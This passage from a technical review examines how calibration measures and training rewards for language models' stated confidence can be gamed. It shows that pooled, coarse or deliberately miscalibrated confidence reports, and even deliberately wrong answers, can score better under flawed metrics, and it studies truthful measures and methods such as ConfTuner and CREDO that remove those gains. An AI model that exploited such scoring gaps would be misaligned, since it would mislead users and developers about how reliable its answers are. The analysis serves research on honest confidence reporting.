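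Whole percentages cause a milder form of this problem. With 1,000 answers and evenly spread success probabilities, each of the 101 values has about ten answers, and a model that reports its success probability to the nearest percent has a measured ECE of about 0.10. A Brier-trained model restricted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has a measured ECE of about 0.03 on the same questions. Its true ECE is 0.016, while the first model's is at most 0.005. An evaluator who gave each reported value its own bin would therefore prefer the coarser scale, because its measured ECE includes less chance error.

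Fixed bins do not fit a discrete scale well either. With ten bins, two of the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 must share a bin. Lu and colleagues put a value that lies on an edge into the lower bin, so 0 and 0.1 share the first one. Under the opposite convention, 0.9 and 1 share the last bin, where overconfidence at 1 can cancel underconfidence at 0.9. In the example with 0.90 and 0.95, the lower-bin convention gives an ECE of 0.05 and the opposite convention gives zero.

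Floating-point rounding can have the same effect. In double-precision arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program that computes bin edges by multiplication may place a stated confidence of 0.3 below the edge it should equal. This affects hardly any answers when confidence is continuous, but on a discrete scale it moves every answer stated at 0.3 to the other bin. An evaluator can prevent this by placing the edges halfway between the allowed values.

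Some evaluators use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers and so can separate answers with the same confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.9, with 200 below and 200 above. Ten equal-mass bins split the 600 into six groups of 100. Even if the model is calibrated, this split raises the expected absolute gap between confidence and accuracy for these answers from 0.010 to 0.024. If the file lists the answers by topic, the six bins may also show differences between topics.

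Manggala and colleagues use equal-mass bins to correct verbalized confidence. Their guarantee assumes that all the scores are distinct, which is rarely true of numbers a model writes, and their algorithm needs a tie-breaking parameter. Ties also made plots of the error rate against the share of questions answered unreliable, so the researchers instead measured accuracy on answers with confidence above each of a fixed set of thresholds.

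### Measures without hard bins

ECE can also jump when the confidence values hardly change. Suppose a model states 0.5 on 100 answers and gets 50 right. If answers are grouped by exact confidence value, its ECE is zero. If each confidence then changes by a different tiny amount, every answer forms its own group and the ECE rises to about 0.5. Gokul and colleagues give such jumps as a reason to use measures that change smoothly with the confidence values.

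The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, replaces bins with a weight function w. It is the largest possible average of (c − z) × w(c), where w(c) must stay between −1 and 1 and can't change by more than c does. This limit on change rules out the jumps in weight that occur at the edges of bins. Without this limit, the result would be ECE by exact value.

The distance to calibration, from Błasiok and colleagues (2023), is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the answers perfectly calibrated. In the version that Hartline and colleagues use, the change may depend on whether an answer was right. In the example with 200 answers, we can move five right answers from 0.90 to 0.95 and five wrong ones from 0.95 to 0.90. The model is then right on 90 of the 100 answers at 0.90 and on 95 of the 100 at 0.95. Moving ten answers by 0.05 is an average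 change of 0.0025 over all 200, so the distance is at most 0.0025.

The smooth calibration error of this example is 0.00125, and Błasiok and colleagues proved that the two measures never differ by more than a factor of two. Both are far below the ECE of 0.05 because confusion between two nearby values adds little to them, while ECE by exact value does not depend on how close the values are. A developer therefore cannot compare these measures with published ECE figures or apply the same cut-off to them.

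### Coarser reports lower the measured error

Suppose a model answers two questions, with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. It can state these honestly or state 0.5 for both. The table gives the measured ECE by exact value for each possible result:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability | ECE, stating 0.4 and 0.6 | ECE, stating 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
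| Right | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected ECE is 0.48 for the honest reports and 0.24 for the coarser ones, which state 0.5 twice. The coarser reports never have a higher ECE than the honest ones, whatever the outcomes. The expected Brier score is instead lower for the honest reports, at 0.24 compared with 0.25.

A model can even gain by being miscalibrated. If it states 0.55 for both questions, its expected ECE is 0.27, still much better than the 0.48 it would get by answering honestly.

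The gain comes from pooling, because the chance errors from two separate reports add up, while under a shared report they can cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, for any list of reports and outcomes, replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error. This holds for ECE, a binned version of ECE, the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration. For ECE, it follows because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values.

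Smooth measures reduce the gain from coarse confidence but don't remove it. In the two-question example, the expected smooth calibration error is 0.264 for honest reports and 0.240 for stating 0.5 twice. More data also reduces the gain. With 500 questions of each kind, the expected ECE is about 0.018 for the honest model and about 0.012 for the pooled model. Coarse confidence therefore has a small advantage when a developer selects models by ECE on a large test set, and a large one when a reward is computed on a handful of answers.

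### Measured error inside a training reward

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use such a small group. They train models of about eight billion parameters to answer questions about images and to state confidence. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and the calibration part of each response's reward is

−(c − z)² + 0.5 × (ECE of the previous group − ECE of this group).

The bracketed bonus is meant to reduce noise in the individual Brier scores. On a hard version of POPE, a test of whether models claim to see objects that are not in the picture, ECE fell from 0.272 with ordinary GRPO training to 0.085.

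As the formula is written, however, the bonus cannot affect training, because all eight responses receive the same bonus and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Ding and colleagues nevertheless report that calibration gets visibly worse without it. Either their code assigns the bonus differently from the formula, or the result comes from chance variation between training runs. The improvement on POPE is therefore better evidence for the rest of the method, including the Brier term and the abstention reward, than for the bonus.

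The bonus would matter in an algorithm that compared rewards across prompts. Suppose four of the eight responses have a success probability of 0.4 and the other four have 0.6, and these values fall in different bins. The expected ECE is 0.207 if the model reports these probabilities honestly and 0.134 if it reports 0.5 for all eight. With a bonus weight of 0.5, reporting 0.5 for every response gains 0.037 per response from the bonus and loses only 0.010 on the Brier score. The combined reward would therefore be higher for the coarser reports, even though it includes a strictly proper score.

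Another approach compares each stated confidence with the group's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this is a steadier target than the correctness of a single response because its variance shrinks as the group grows. They use both the group's accuracy and each response's own correctness. Tan and colleagues point out that the reward is not a proper score because it is based on the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence.

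The absolute difference also favours a limited set of confidence values, even if the prompt allows every number. If the target is only the accuracy of a group of eight, it can take nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. The confidence with the smallest expected absolute error is the median of that accuracy, which is also one of the nine values apart from rare ties. A model with a success probability of 0.7 does best by stating 0.75, and one with any probability above 0.917 does best by stating 1. Squaring the difference would fix this, because the expected squared error is smallest at the group's average accuracy, which is the model's success probability.

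The method of Ma and colleagues still helped a very overconfident model, Qwen3-8B, whose average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was about as high as under ordinary GRPO, perhaps because the method applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. An incentive to round to eighths matters little compared with an initial error of 0.435, but it could matter more once a model is nearly calibrated.

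One-sided measures are even easier to exploit. To track overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They use it for evaluation, but if it were used as a reward, a model would get a perfect score by always stating a confidence of 0.

### Squared sums remove the gain

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced this requirement in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* and found that all existing measures were far from meeting it. The Brier score is truthful, but it does not isolate calibration. A model that reports its true success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 however many questions it answers, whereas its calibration error should approach zero as the number of questions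 grows.

Hartline and colleagues found that a small change to binned ECE is enough to make it truthful when the outcomes are independent. For each bin, take the sum of c − z, square it, and do not divide by the number of answers in the bin. The measure is

(1/N²) Σₘ [Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)]².

In the two-question example, pooling no longer gains anything, because both policies have an expected total of 0.48 before the division by N², which is the same for both. Honest reports form two groups, each with an expected square of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Stating 0.5 twice forms one group, whose sum is 1 minus the number of right answers. The expected square of this sum is the variance of that number, which is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 because the variances of independent outcomes add.

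Squaring alone would not have stopped pooled reports from scoring better than honest ones. The usual squared version of ECE averages the error within each bin, squares that average, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers. The result is 0.24 for the honest reports and 0.12 for the pooled ones, where lower is better. Large bins look better because the error is divided by bin size.

The general proof has the same two parts. For any reports and any bins, the expected measure is

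(1/N²) Σₘ [Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)]² + (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second term is chance error, which does not depend on the reports. The first term is never negative and is zero for honest reports. The bins may depend on the stated confidence in any way, and may even be random, as long as they do not depend on which answers were right.

This allows ties, because on a fixed list of questions, stating 0.5 for two questions with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 scores exactly as well as stating the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues prove that when questions are drawn at random and the model has to use one rule for all of them, only the true probabilities give the lowest expected error. Suppose each of two questions is equally likely to have a success probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Before the division by N², a model that always states 0.5 has an expected error of 0.50, compared with 0.48 for an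 honest one.

### Choosing the bins

The measure is truthful for any choice of bins, but not every choice makes it useful. With a single bin, the formula only compares average confidence with overall accuracy, so it misses errors that cancel out. Hartline and colleagues offer two better choices.

The first uses equal-mass bins and breaks ties at random. The number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so 1,000 answers go into ten bins. On a discrete scale, random tie-breaking still splits answers with the same confidence into several bins, but this no longer changes the expected error of honest reports.

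The second is the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It splits the confidence scale at a threshold q, squares the sum of c − z on each side, adds the two squares and divides by N². It then averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so no single bin edge matters much. A small change in the confidence values changes ATB only slightly. Computing ATB takes little more time than sorting the answers.

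ATB detects the cancelling errors at 0.90 and 0.95 because some thresholds fall between them. But only 5% of thresholds do, and the squared sums are small, so ATB would be 0.00006 with unlimited data. The chance term, 0.069/N, exceeds this signal until the sample reaches about 1,100 answers. Using absolute values instead of squares gives 0.0025. That version always stays within a factor of three of the distance to calibration, but it is not truthful.

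Hartline and colleagues report no experiments, and their theorems do not imply that ATB is a better training reward than the Brier score. For a calibrated model, the expected value of any measure in this family is the expected Brier score divided by N. In a batch of 100 answers, the advantage of honest reports over calibrated pooled reports would therefore be one hundredth of their advantage under the Brier score. The benefit of the new measures is in evaluation, where a developer wants a number that approaches zero only for a calibrated model.

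### When the model also chooses the answer

These theorems treat the outcomes as fixed, like rain in a weather forecast. A language model chooses its answer, so it also chooses which outcome the evaluator scores. Lu and colleagues show that truthfulness can fail in this case.

Suppose one answer to a question has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 10% chance. A model that gives the better answer and states 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the chance error. A model that gives the worse answer and states 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both reports are calibrated, but the worse answer scores better on this measure. The Brier score without a correctness bonus encourages deliberate errors for the same reason.

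Lu and colleagues correct the measure by adding (1/N) × (1 − accuracy). The correction is at most 1/N, so it disappears in large samples, but it is just large enough to make the best answer and an honest confidence the best choice. For a single answer, the corrected measure is

(c − z)² + 1 − z,

which is exactly 1 minus the RLCR reward. Damani and colleagues designed RLCR as a training reward and Lu and colleagues wanted a truthful calibration measure, yet they arrived at the same formula. A developer who scores single answers with RLCR therefore already uses the corrected measure.

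For a calibrated model with N answers, the expected corrected error is (1 − R)/N, where R is the expected RLCR reward. In the example with ten options, the expected error is 0.75/N for the better answer and 0.99/N for the worse one.

### Rankings of image classifiers

Lu and colleagues also prove that a truthful measure never gives the more informative of two calibrated models a higher expected error. Merging two of a calibrated model's confidence values and relabelling them with their joint accuracy can therefore never lower its expected error. A measure that violates this rule may reward coarse reports by an amount that depends on the bins, in which case changing the number of bins could reverse a ranking of models.

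They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. For the main comparison, they trained one small network 40 times on different amounts of data, saved versions during each run, and evaluated them on 5,000 test images. Before each test, they adjusted the network's probabilities with a single parameter, which left the networks close to calibrated. The table gives the rank correlation between classification error and each calibration measure. A value near 1 means better classifiers also had lower calibration error.

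| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 |
| Squared sums, without correction | 0.966 | 0.045 | −0.121 |
| Squared sums, with correction | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 |
| Squared sums for each category | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

With ECE, the better classifiers look better calibrated when there are 2,000 bins but worse calibrated when there are five. For the two truthful measures, in the last two rows, the direction does not change with the number of bins. The contrast was weaker across nine network architectures, where the correlations for ECE were 0.974, 0.654 and 0.604.

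With 2,000 bins, each bin holds an average of 2.5 images, so most of the measured ECE is chance error. Chance error is smaller for accurate, confident classifiers, so the high correlation does not show that ECE in 2,000 bins is a good measure. The truthful measures should also follow the quality of the classifier, because for calibrated models their expected values equal a proper loss divided by the number of images. The experiment shows that they rank nearly calibrated models consistently, but it does not test how well they detect miscalibration. Lu and colleagues warn that the measures' guarantees may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because such models are often poorly calibrated.

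The corrected measure is also much less reliable with five bins than with 2,000, and chance probably explains much of the difference. For a calibrated model, the sum of five squared bin errors typically varies between test sets by about 60% of its average. The per-category measure averages over 100 categories, which evens out much of this variation.

### Truthful only on average

Such variation matters when a developer picks the model with the lowest measured error. In the two-question example, both policies have an average squared error of 0.48 before the division by N². The honest reports score 0.32, 0.52 or 0.72, depending on the outcomes, while stating 0.5 twice scores 0 with probability 0.52 and 1 otherwise. A developer who compared both policies on the same outcomes and kept the one with the lower score would therefore choose the coarse reports 52% of the time, even though the measure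 is truthful. The Brier score does no better on so little data, because stating 0.5 twice always gives an average of 0.25 and the honest reports average more than that with probability 0.64.

More answers solve this problem for the Brier score but not for the squared sums. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, half with a success probability of 0.4 and half with 0.6, sorted into ten equal-mass bins. The expected squared sum is about 4% lower for a model that honestly reports these probabilities than for one that always states 0.5, but each measured sum has a standard deviation of about 45% of its average. A single test set therefore ranks the two models little better than a coin flip would. Adding answers without adding bins does not help, because the average and the standard deviation shrink together. The Brier scores differ by 0.01, about three times the standard error of the difference,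 so they would almost always rank the honest model first.

The theorems also need independent outcomes, since otherwise the variance of a sum may not equal the sum of the variances. Suppose two questions depend on the same fact, so that the model gets both right or both wrong, each with probability 0.5. If it honestly states 0.5 for both and they share a bin, the squared sum is always 1. If it states 0.49 and 0.51 and these fall in different bins, the total is only about 0.50, so the measure favours a distinction that the model invented.

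A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can reduce the measured error in further ways. Gokul and colleagues describe one who forecasts fair coin flips and then events whose outcomes are certain. Suppose the forecaster states 0.5 for each of 100 flips, and 53 come up heads. The forecaster can then state 0.5 for six events that are certain not to happen, so that 53 of the 106 events given that value happened, which looks perfectly calibrated. An agent that learns whether each step succeeded before stating its next confidence could do the same, but a model that answers a batch of separate questions could not.

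Gokul and colleagues prove that, in this sequential setting, a measure that distinguishes calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones in large samples cannot be exactly truthful, though it can be nearly so. Haghtalab and colleagues had already built a measure under which honesty is optimal up to a constant factor. Gokul and colleagues bring that factor very close to 1 by subtracting a small allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adding a lightly weighted squared error.

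All these results assume that the model can state its true probabilities. Suppose it can state only 0.5 or 1, and it answers two questions, each with a 0.7 probability of being right. Under the Brier score, its best choice is 0.5 for both. Under ATB, before the division by N², stating 0.5 for both adds 0.16 to the chance error, while stating 0.5 for one and 1 for the other adds only 0.07. The model therefore does better under ATB by giving different confidence values to two answers that are equally likely to be right, because underconfidence in one partly cancels overconfidence in the other.

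## Stating a confidence between two allowed values

Suppose a model may state its confidence only in tenths, and its success probability is 0.62. A language model samples its words at random, so it could write 0.6 in 80% of its responses and 0.7 in the other 20%, for an average of 0.62. Under the Brier score, this policy does worse than writing 0.6 every time.

### Why randomising does not pay

Let C be a random report with average c̄. For either outcome z,

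average of (C − z)² = (c̄ − z)² + variance of C.

Stating 0.6 80% of the time and 0.7 20% of the time gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.0016. The average is the correct 0.62, so the expected Brier score is higher than that of always stating 0.62 by just this variance. Always stating 0.6 has no variance and is off by 0.02, which adds only 0.0004. Always stating 0.7 adds 0.0064.

The same is true of other scoring rules. The expected score of a random report is a weighted average of the expected scores of the values in the mixture, so it can't be better than the best of them. Under the log score, the mixture adds 0.0036 to the expected loss, while a constant 0.6 adds 0.0008. Randomising is harmless only at a switch point, where the two values have the same expected score. Under the Brier score, for example, when the success probability is 0.65, reporting 0.6, 0.7 or any mixture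 of the two adds 0.0025.

Randomising doesn't help calibration either. If every answer has a success probability of 0.62, the mixture of 0.6 and 0.7 makes average confidence equal to accuracy, but the answers given 0.6 and the answers given 0.7 are both right 62% of the time. The ECE by exact value is 0.032, compared with 0.02 for a constant 0.6. A user also sees different confidences on answers that are equally likely to be right.

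In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the variance a tax. They prove that a model that samples its confidence as text either incurs this tax or settles on a single value for each response, and they extend the result to every loss that curves upward. They compare this model with one that states the average of its reports, but the scale may not allow that average. A model that settles on one value for each response can also still use different values for different responses, so the theorem doesn't explain why trained models use so few values, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

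### ConfTuner scores every allowed value at once

In reinforcement learning, the model samples one confidence and the reward scores that sample. *ConfTuner* instead scores all the allowed values together. The model writes its answer and then "Confidence:". At the next position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The method keeps only the tokens on the allowed list, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes the tokenized Brier score,

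Σ qᵢ (vᵢ − z)²,

where vᵢ is the value of token i and qᵢ is its rescaled probability. One list runs from 0 to 100 and stands for percentages. The other runs from 0 to 9 and stands for ninths, so "6" counts as 0.667 and "9" as 1. Because the method looks at a single position, each value has to be a single token.

This loss equals the average Brier score the model would get by sampling its confidence, so it has the same best policy. But the trainer can compute its gradient directly, without the noise from sampling the confidence. Each training question requires one response and a judgment of whether that response is right.

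When the success probability is 0.62 and the allowed values are tenths, moving one percentage point of probability from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.00006, regardless of how much has already moved. The loss therefore pushes all the probability onto 0.6. The general theorem follows from the same reasoning, because the expected loss is linear in the token probabilities and is therefore lowest when all the probability is on the token whose value is nearest the success probability.

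*ConfTuner* reports results for three open models, each finetuned on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. The arrows show the change from the original model to the finetuned one:

| Model | Scale | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 100 | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Ministral-8B | 0 to 9 | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |
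| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 to 9 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |

Qwen's remaining error arose because it had not learned the policy that the theorem describes. The coarse scale can't be the cause, because the nearest value on a scale of ninths is never more than 5.6 percentage points away, and Ministral did far better on the same scale. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.061 with the digits 0 to 9, not much worse than its 0.041 with percentages.

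The training needed only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors, whereas SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates confidence from repeated sampling, used 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions. Like the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the training gives no credit for deliberate errors, but accuracy still fell slightly in most tests, for example from 36% to 33% for Llama on HotpotQA.

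The finetuned models also did better when the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low", a format they had not been trained on. Average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral. Each model scored lower than it did with numbers, as one would expect, because a scale with three values produces many ties. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Ministral's AUROC was exactly 0.5, perhaps because it used the same word for every answer.

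Llama could also express its uncertainty in its own words, such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". When GPT-4o translated these phrases into percentages, the average AUROC was 0.68 and the ECE was 0.15. The training had therefore improved how Llama expressed uncertainty in words, as well as its choice of numbers.

### Scoring the average instead

A small change to the loss removes the pull toward a single token. Instead of averaging the scores of the tokens, the trainer can score their average:

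(Σ qᵢ vᵢ − z)².

By the variance identity, the two losses differ by the variance of the report. The table shows what each one adds to the expected Brier score of an honest report when the success probability is 0.62 and the model divides its probability between 0.6 and 0.7:

| Probability on 0.7 | Average report | Average of the scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
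| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.0034 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

Scoring the average makes the 80/20 split optimal. The model's report is the average, which can take any value between the lowest and highest token values, so two tokens worth 0 and 1 are enough to express every probability. If the trainer averaged the two tokens' scores instead, the expected loss would be linear in the probability placed on the 1 token, and a model with a success probability of 0.62 would do best to put all its probability on that token.

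A confidence that a program computes from token probabilities in this way is called a readout. Researchers used the same idea earlier for models that grade texts with a digit. *TRACT* (2025) explains that the probability-weighted average of the digits is the best guess under squared error. But this average can still have large errors if the model's training treated the digits as unrelated symbols, so later methods put the average into the training loss.

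*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings this loss into reinforcement learning. The usual algorithms assume that the reward stays fixed when the model's parameters change, but here the reward depends on the model's own digit probabilities, so the correct gradient has two parts. One makes reasoning that led to a good grade more likely, and the other adjusts the digit probabilities directly. When a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters was trained this way, the correlation between its grades and the reference grades was 8.4 points higher than after supervised finetuning.

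A reward on sampled tokens can also produce a continuous report if the reward depends on the probability the model gave to the sampled token. Suppose a model judges its own answer by writing "right" with probability w or "wrong" with probability 1 − w. Its reward is 1 if the judgment is true and 0 if it is false, minus the probability it gave to that judgment. If the answer has a 0.62 chance of being correct, "right" earns 0.62 − w on average and "wrong" earns w − 0.62, so training moves w toward 0.62. Without the subtraction, "right" earns more on average than "wrong" at every value of w, so w rises to 1.

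*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the general result. If the model chooses option k with probability wₖ, and yₖ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the expected update is

Σ wₖ (yₖ − wₖ) ∇ln wₖ = Σ (yₖ − wₖ) ∇wₖ = −½ ∇ Σ (wₖ − yₖ)².

This is half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. The trainer must treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number. If the gradient also passed through it, the model in the example would settle at 0.56 instead of 0.62.

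*SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, compares this reward with a supervised loss. In all three pairs of training runs, ECE was lower with the reward than with the supervised loss (0.093 vs. 0.099, 0.071 vs. 0.100, and 0.064 vs. 0.079), at about the same accuracy.

### CREDO reads confidence from two tokens

CREDO (short for Confidence Readout), the method of Fan and colleagues, trains a two-token readout inside reinforcement learning. The model solves the problem, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its solution, and ends with one of two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence. A program then computes

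c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

The value of c is the same whichever of the two tokens the model writes. The training loss is (c − t)², and the trainer computes its gradient directly. The target t is the average of the response's outcome (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question.

Mixing in the group's share, as Ma and colleagues do, cuts the variance of t for a given question to about a third of the variance of the outcome alone. But the honest probability is then no longer the best value of c. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, but one response contains a clean derivation and has a 90% chance of being right. Fan and colleagues' formula gives 0.725 as the best readout for that response. In single training runs, using the outcome alone lowered ECE on coding problems from 0.052 to 0.034 but raised it slightly in mathematics, from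 0.094 to 0.101.

Reinforcement learning still trains the text. The answer earns credit for being right and for following the format, and the analysis earns credit when c comes close to t. The confidence therefore can't increase the credit a wrong answer earns. CREDO also gives more weight in training to responses with surprising outcomes, such as a right answer with a confidence of 0.1. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% in coding.

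Fan and colleagues compared CREDO with RLCR and with DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues that rewards answer and confidence separately. They trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method, on 9,500 problems in mathematics or in coding. CREDO had the highest average accuracy, at 75.2% in mathematics (DCPO 72.2%, RLCR 68.2%) and 60.0% in coding (57.6% and 55.3%). The table gives calibration. For the other methods, the arrow shows what happened when the researchers replaced the sampled number with an average computed from the digit probabilities:

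| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Coding ECE | Coding AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.199 → 0.192 | 0.775 → 0.864 | 0.182 → 0.155 | 0.753 → 0.833 |
| RLCR | 0.159 → 0.163 | 0.831 → 0.852 | 0.075 → 0.080 | 0.815 → 0.818 |
| DCPO | 0.217 → 0.188 | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.153 → 0.152 | 0.776 → 0.849 |
| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO's lead is clear in mathematics. In coding, CREDO's ECE varied by about 0.02 between runs, so it is hard to tell apart from RLCR's. The difference was larger on unfamiliar problems. Models trained on mathematics and tested on coding had an ECE of 0.138 with CREDO and 0.228 with RLCR. Models trained on coding and tested on mathematics had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR.

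A readout also gives a user finer control over which answers to accept, because answers with equal confidence pass or fail a threshold together. In mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO, 21 for the model trained on correctness alone and 15 for RLCR. In coding, CREDO offered 932 and the others between 10 and 17. DCPO gave half of all coding answers its highest confidence value, so no threshold could pick out the best quarter.

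Accuracy on the accepted answers is a better test than the number of thresholds, since adding random decimals to each stated confidence would also create hundreds of thresholds. Among each model's highest-confidence 80% of mathematics answers, 96.2% of CREDO's were right, compared with 94.1% for DCPO and 91.0% for RLCR. Part of this advantage comes from CREDO's higher accuracy on all questions. In coding, the results were close, at 68.6% for CREDO and 67.9% for DCPO.

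### What digit averages could and could not repair

Fan and colleagues computed a digit average by weighting each confidence value by the probability the model gives it at the position where it writes its confidence. If the model gives 0.8 a probability of 30% and 0.9 a probability of 70%, the average is 0.87. This requires no retraining, and it raised AUROC for every model in the table. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were right that was missing from the sampled number. In coding, averaging brought DCPO's AUROC level with CREDO's.

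But ECE hardly changed in most cases, so random sampling was not the main cause of the miscalibration. The Brier scores support this. By the variance identity, replacing a sampled report with its average should lower the Brier score by the variance of the report. For the untrained model, the drop was 0.029 in mathematics and 0.022 in coding. After training, it was at most 0.007 in five of the six cases in the table. These are rough estimates of the variance, because the average uses only the first decimal and so counts 0.95 as 0.9. The trained models had mostly settled on one value for each response, and that value was often too high. The model trained only on correctness in mathematics had also settled, so models can settle without a calibration reward.

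*ConfTuner* reports a similar result for probabilities read from a model without training them. It asked the original Llama model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. The average AUROC was 0.67, about the same as after finetuning, but the ECE was 0.34 instead of 0.11. Since the ordering is good in such cases, a developer could probably fix much of the calibration by replacing each probability with the measured accuracy of the answers that received it.

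Training on the digit average did much worse than training on two tokens in a single run in mathematics, although in theory it should work as well, since both losses score an average. With the rest of CREDO unchanged, the digit version had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for the two-token version. Fan and colleagues conclude that digits provide a weaker training signal.

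The reason may be mathematical. Suppose the model puts 99% of its probability on "9" and 1% on "8", for an average of 0.899. A small proportional change in the odds between these two digits moves the average only about one ninetieth as far as the same change moves a two-token readout at 0.9. A model that starts out strongly favoring one digit would therefore learn slowly, even though the loss has the right optimum.

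Fan and colleagues also kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward. ECE rose to 0.262, which they take as evidence that the direct gradient is essential. But if they used the same reward as for the analysis text, 1 − (c − t)², it was the same whether the model wrote "high" or "low", so on average it did not shift the balance between them. The ECE was indeed close to the 0.241 they found with no calibration loss. The reward in *Narrow Decision Models*, which does depend on the chosen token, would have been a fairer test.

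### What a readout costs

A readout needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and two of those models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, can't run with reasoning off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists such requests as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Developers who use these services therefore can't compute readouts, though the companies can for their own models.

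An outside developer could estimate a readout by sampling the final token many times. With 100 samples, an estimate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the service returns only whole responses, each sample also contains new reasoning and perhaps a different answer. The developer could instead have a small open model rate the closed model's answers. In *ConfTuner*, a finetuned Llama model did this for GPT-4o, and the average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

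The text of the response doesn't contain the readout. A CREDO model with a readout of 0.62 writes the "high" token 62% of the time, and a reader who sees that token can't tell the answer from one with a readout of 0.99. The interface therefore has to print the readout beside the answer, and a program that passes the response to another model has to insert it into the text. Either can round the readout to a whole percentage without changing the training incentive, because the training loss uses the unrounded value.

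## How models use a confidence scale before training

Users without access to a readout must rely on the number the model writes. A prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 allows 101 values, but models use only a few of them.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this in six models without training them. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0, meaning "no confidence at all", to 100, meaning "absolute certainty". The temperature was zero, so the models did not choose their words at random. The table gives averages over the three datasets:

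| Model | Commonest value | Its share of reports | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values used | Right when stating the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |

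Between 89% and 97% of the models' confidence reports were multiples of five, compared with about three quarters of the human forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. This rounding does little harm by itself, because it moves a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. But when the models gave their most common value, they were right 10 to 29 percentage points less often than it implied, even though lower values were available.

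Earlier researchers noticed the same tendencies. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) found that various models repeat a few fixed expressions of high confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues write in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) that Xiong and colleagues reported systematic overconfidence in 2024.

### Coarser and finer scales

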